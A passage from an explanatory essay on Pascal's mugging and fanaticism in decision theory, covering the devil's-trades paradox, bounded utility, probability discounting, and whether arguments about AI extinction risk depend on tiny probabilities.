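| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value gambles must have one of three properties:

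- A reckless theory tells her to give up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently large one.
- A timid theory at some point lets her refuse a trade like the devil's, however many years he adds.
- A non-transitive theory allows her to prefer each ticket to the one before and yet not prefer the last to the first.

The proof follows the same steps as the story. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough payoff can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A finite number of slight falls can bring the probability as close to zero as you like. If preferences are also transitive, so that preferring C to B and B to A means preferring C to A, the last ticket must be better than the first.

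Few people are willing to give up transitivity. If the woman preferred every ticket to the one before but also preferred the first ticket to the last, the devil could charge her a small fee for each trade and keep her trading through the same tickets until she ran out of money.

### Taking every trade

Wilkinson would accept the last ticket, at least when the payoff benefits the world and not just the chooser. He calls this fanaticism, which is Beckstead and Thomas's recklessness under another name. Most people find it absurd, but Wilkinson argues that we shouldn't trust intuitions about very small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. This is a good reason to doubt our reaction to the last ticket, and also a reason to doubt our approval of the later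 trades, which involve tiny probabilities too.

Wilkinson's better argument is about scale. Suppose someone prefers a 10 per cent chance of saving 100,000 lives to saving 100 for certain. If we multiply both payoffs by ten, the choice has the same structure, so she should presumably prefer a 10 per cent chance of saving a million lives to saving 1,000 for certain. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either let such preferences change with scale or be absurdly sensitive to probability. In the second case, there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, where no payoff at the lower one, however large, is better than even a trivial payoff at the higher one.

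But fanaticism also has strange consequences. For someone with unbounded utility, the St Petersburg gamble is better than any prize it could yield. Suppose she has played it and is about to learn what she won. Whatever the amount, she will want to exchange it for a new play, and will pay a fee to do so. She knows this before she looks, although she has no reason to think the second play is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a similar problem, even if it doesn't use expected utility. Such a theory must either value some gamble above all of that gamble's possible outcomes, or deny the principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case.

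Paul Christiano proved a related result from two assumptions. The first is that there is a series of outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where X₁ is better than X₀ and an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome is always better than having the current one for certain. (Utilities of 0, 3, 9, 27 and so on have this property.) The second is that replacing the possible outcomes of a gamble with better prospects improves the gamble. He then considers a gamble G with a 1/2 chance of X₁, a 1/4 chance of X₂, a 1/8 chance of X₃ and so on.

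1. Replace X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, replace X₂ with an even chance of X₀ or X₃, and continue in this way. Every replacement is an improvement, so the new gamble, H, is better than G.
2. Add up the probabilities in H. There is a 1/2 chance of X₀, a 1/4 chance of X₂, a 1/8 chance of X₃ and so on.
3. H is therefore the same as G except that it has X₀ where G has X₁. Since X₀ is worse than X₁, H is worse than G, which contradicts step 1.

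One reply is that nobody has to be able to rank gambles with infinitely many outcomes. That would avoid the contradiction, but a prior over all computer programs already makes every act a gamble of this kind. Ord's hyperreal expectations could also avoid it. If we always count the outcomes in order of size, H has a lower expected utility than G, and the mistake is in step 1. But then improving every part of a gamble can make the whole worse, which is hard to accept.

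Fanaticism about finite payoffs also implies fanaticism about infinite ones. A reckless person prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite number of happy years to a hundred happy years for certain. An infinite number of happy years is better still, so she must also prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of that. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero and any finite alternative. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. Someone who accepts fanaticism to deal with the mugger therefore also needs an answer to the original Wager.

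### Putting a limit on utility

If the woman's utility has an upper limit, she can refuse one of the devil's trades and still maximise expected utility. Suppose x years of happy life have a utility of x/(x + 1,000), which is always less than 1. She will accept the first six trades and get a ticket for a million years, which has a utility of 0.999001 if it wins. If that ticket wins with probability p, its expected utility is 0.999001p. The next ticket is 0.1 per cent less likely to win, so its expected utility is less than 0.999p. She will refuse it whether it offers ten million years or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

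This is a sensible place to stop, and some people may have such preferences about their own lives. Such preferences are harder to defend when they concern the lives of others. If the same formula applies to the number of lives saved, preferences change with scale in the way Wilkinson described. A 10 per cent chance of saving 100,000 lives has a utility of 0.099, slightly more than the 0.091 of saving 100 for certain. But a 10 per cent chance of saving a million has a utility of only 0.0999, less than the 0.5 of saving 1,000 for certain.

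Limits on the value of the whole world cause a stranger problem, which Wilkinson calls the Egyptology Objection. Suppose a donor applies the formula to all the happy lives that ever exist. She can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of saving 20,000.

| Other happy lives that have ever existed | Utility gained by saving 1,000 for certain | Expected utility gained by the gamble |
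|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.0000020 |

With no other happy lives, the safe option is much better, but with a million, the gamble is about twice as good. She might therefore need to find out how many people were happy in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to save today. Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell have objected to this argument against limits, and Wilkinson defends it against them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

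The donor could apply the limit only to the difference she makes, which would leave Egypt out of the calculation. She would then always choose the safe option. But if 1,000 donors faced separate choices like this and all chose the safe option, they would save a million people. The gambles would together have saved about two million, and almost certainly more than one million.

A limit on utility can even encourage other long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure the past was as happy as the present. If they are right, the world is already close to the limit, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. But if a conspiracy has hidden a terrible past, the world is far from the limit, and even a small benefit would add much more. The citizens might therefore do better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

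A lower limit is worse, because it implies that once things are bad enough, additional suffering hardly matters. Someone with such a limit would sometimes refuse to reduce a possible 10⁸⁰ years of torture to 10¹⁰ if doing so made the torture very slightly more likely.

Ord adds that many people adopted limits only to avoid infinite expected utilities. This seems a poor reason to stop caring about additional lives if better mathematics can solve the problem. But Ord accepts that the new mathematics leaves fanaticism in place, so someone who can't accept the devil's last ticket still has a reason to set a limit. Christiano favours something close to a limit. He might care twice as much about a universe of size 10³⁰ as about one of size 10²⁰, or hardly any more, but not ten billion times as much.

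### Ignoring small probabilities

The third approach keeps utility unbounded but treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero in decisions. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends it, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Discounting isn't the reverse of inflating a credence, provided that the person keeps her real credence and uses it when new evidence arrives. The mugger's victim could honestly say, "I give your story a chance of one in 10³⁰¹⁰, and I don't act on chances that small."

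Monton argues that maximising expected utility does well only over a long series of choices, and that people don't live long enough for that. If you take a gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 times, you still have a 99.9 per cent chance of never winning. Wilkinson replies that the argument is weaker when the aim is to improve the world, because many people are making such choices and some of their long shots will succeed. This reply holds for chances of one in a million, but no realistic number of people would make a chance of 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ likely to succeed.

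The main difficulty with a rule of ignoring outcomes below some probability threshold is deciding what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of an even chance of ten happy years. We could treat the ten years as a single outcome with a probability of one half. Or we could list the different ways those years might go in such detail that each has a probability below the threshold, and then under the rule we would ignore all of them.

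Dividing up decisions causes the same problem. Suppose driving without a seat belt adds a one-in-a-million chance of death to each journey, and a driver ignores chances below one in 100,000. She will never have a reason to fasten her belt, although over 50,000 journeys the added chance of death is about 5 per cent.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest an improved version, which they call tail discounting. You rank everything that could happen from worst to best and ignore the extreme ends, except to break ties, rather than looking at outcomes one at a time. If the threshold is one in 100,000, you ignore the best possibilities with a combined probability of one in 100,000, and do the same with the worst. The ten happy years then still count, however finely you divide them.

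The threshold still causes problems. If the probability of saving 10⁸⁰ lives is just below it and the probability of saving one life is just above it, the first prospect counts for less than the second. Raising the first probability by a trillionth of a per cent could reverse that ranking. The rule also permits long shots that are only slightly more likely than the ones it rejects. With a threshold of 0.00001, the devil could still persuade the woman to give up any number of guaranteed years for a 0.000011 chance of a larger number.

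Nicholas Smith argues that we may ignore probabilities below some threshold because people can't calculate with perfect precision. If we may ignore a probability of exactly zero, he suggests, we may also ignore one close to zero. Wilkinson answers that the same allowance for imprecision would apply to the new threshold. If we may ignore anything below ε, we may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, until we may ignore everything.

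Whether to ignore a possibility may depend on something other than its probability. Hájek and Jackson imagine a warlord who will release a medicine that could save millions of lives if you give her your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is extremely unlikely, but paying her seems more reasonable than paying Pascal's mugger. Some philosophers therefore propose ignoring possibilities that are far-fetched, not just improbable. *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, also lists a proposal to discount possibilities based on what a person knows. These proposals match many people's reactions, but there is no generally accepted account of what makes a possibility far-fetched.

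A more general result suggests that no rule of this kind will fully succeed. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism in every case must give up one of three plausible principles: a ban on cyclic preferences, a minimal principle that a gamble with better outcomes is better, or the principle that any outcome could be improved or made worse. A compromise is to let rational people differ in how much weight they give to long shots, as long as they avoid the extremes on both sides. This fits the evidence best, because every uniform rule has some consequence that looks clearly wrong, but it leaves the donor to decide for herself about the positronium.

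### Which arguments are Pascalian

Most decisions about unlikely disasters don't raise these problems, though people often call them Pascalian. Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, which would cost its owner $300,000. The expected loss is $300, but paying $400 for insurance is reasonable because losing a home hurts far more than paying a small premium. This argument depends on the chance being about 1 in 1,000. If it were one in a billion, nobody should pay $400. People also sometimes give small chances too little weight. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

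One can test whether an argument is Pascalian by keeping the stakes fixed and repeatedly dividing the probability by a million. If the recommendation soon changes, the argument depends on evidence about the probability, as arguments about insurance do. The argument is Pascalian if the recommendation would stay the same after any number of divisions, or if its defender can always increase the stakes to make up for them.

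Concern about the risks of advanced AI does not usually rest on a tiny probability, though critics sometimes dismiss it as a Pascal's wager. People who work on AI safety commonly put the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and a few put it at 99 per cent. These figures may well be too high, since people who think the danger is great are more likely to choose such work. A sceptic might say 1 per cent, but even that is about the share of Americans in prison or jail, which few people would call negligible.

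Suppose the chance of human extinction is 1 per cent and a programme would reduce it to 0.9 per cent. With about 8 billion people alive, the programme would save an expected 8 million lives, not counting anyone born later. If both probabilities were a million times smaller, it would save an expected 8 lives, and spending billions of dollars on it would be a poor use of the money. The argument for the programme depends on how large the probabilities are, so it is not Pascalian. Someone who rejects the argument needs to dispute the 1 per cent estimate or the programme's effect on the risk.

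Other arguments about AI do depend on tiny probabilities. A single donor may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, which would save an expected 8 of the people now alive. At one in a trillion, the expected number falls to 0.008, so the probability still matters. It matters much less if the donor also counts everyone who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that lowering the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. If the future could contain 10⁵² lives, even a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of securing it would be worth an expected trillion lives.

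That argument is Pascalian even if the risk of extinction from AI is high. It depends on the probability that a particular act leads to a vast future, and a high risk of extinction makes such a future less likely. Hájek and Jackson describe an even clearer case, Derek Leben's argument that the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits because it might lead to an infinite loss. If any chance of an infinite loss is decisive, a one-in-a-trillion chance counts as much against pursuing AI as a 10 per cent chance. The same reasoning would also condemn abandoning AI if there were any chance that doing so would lead to an infinite loss.
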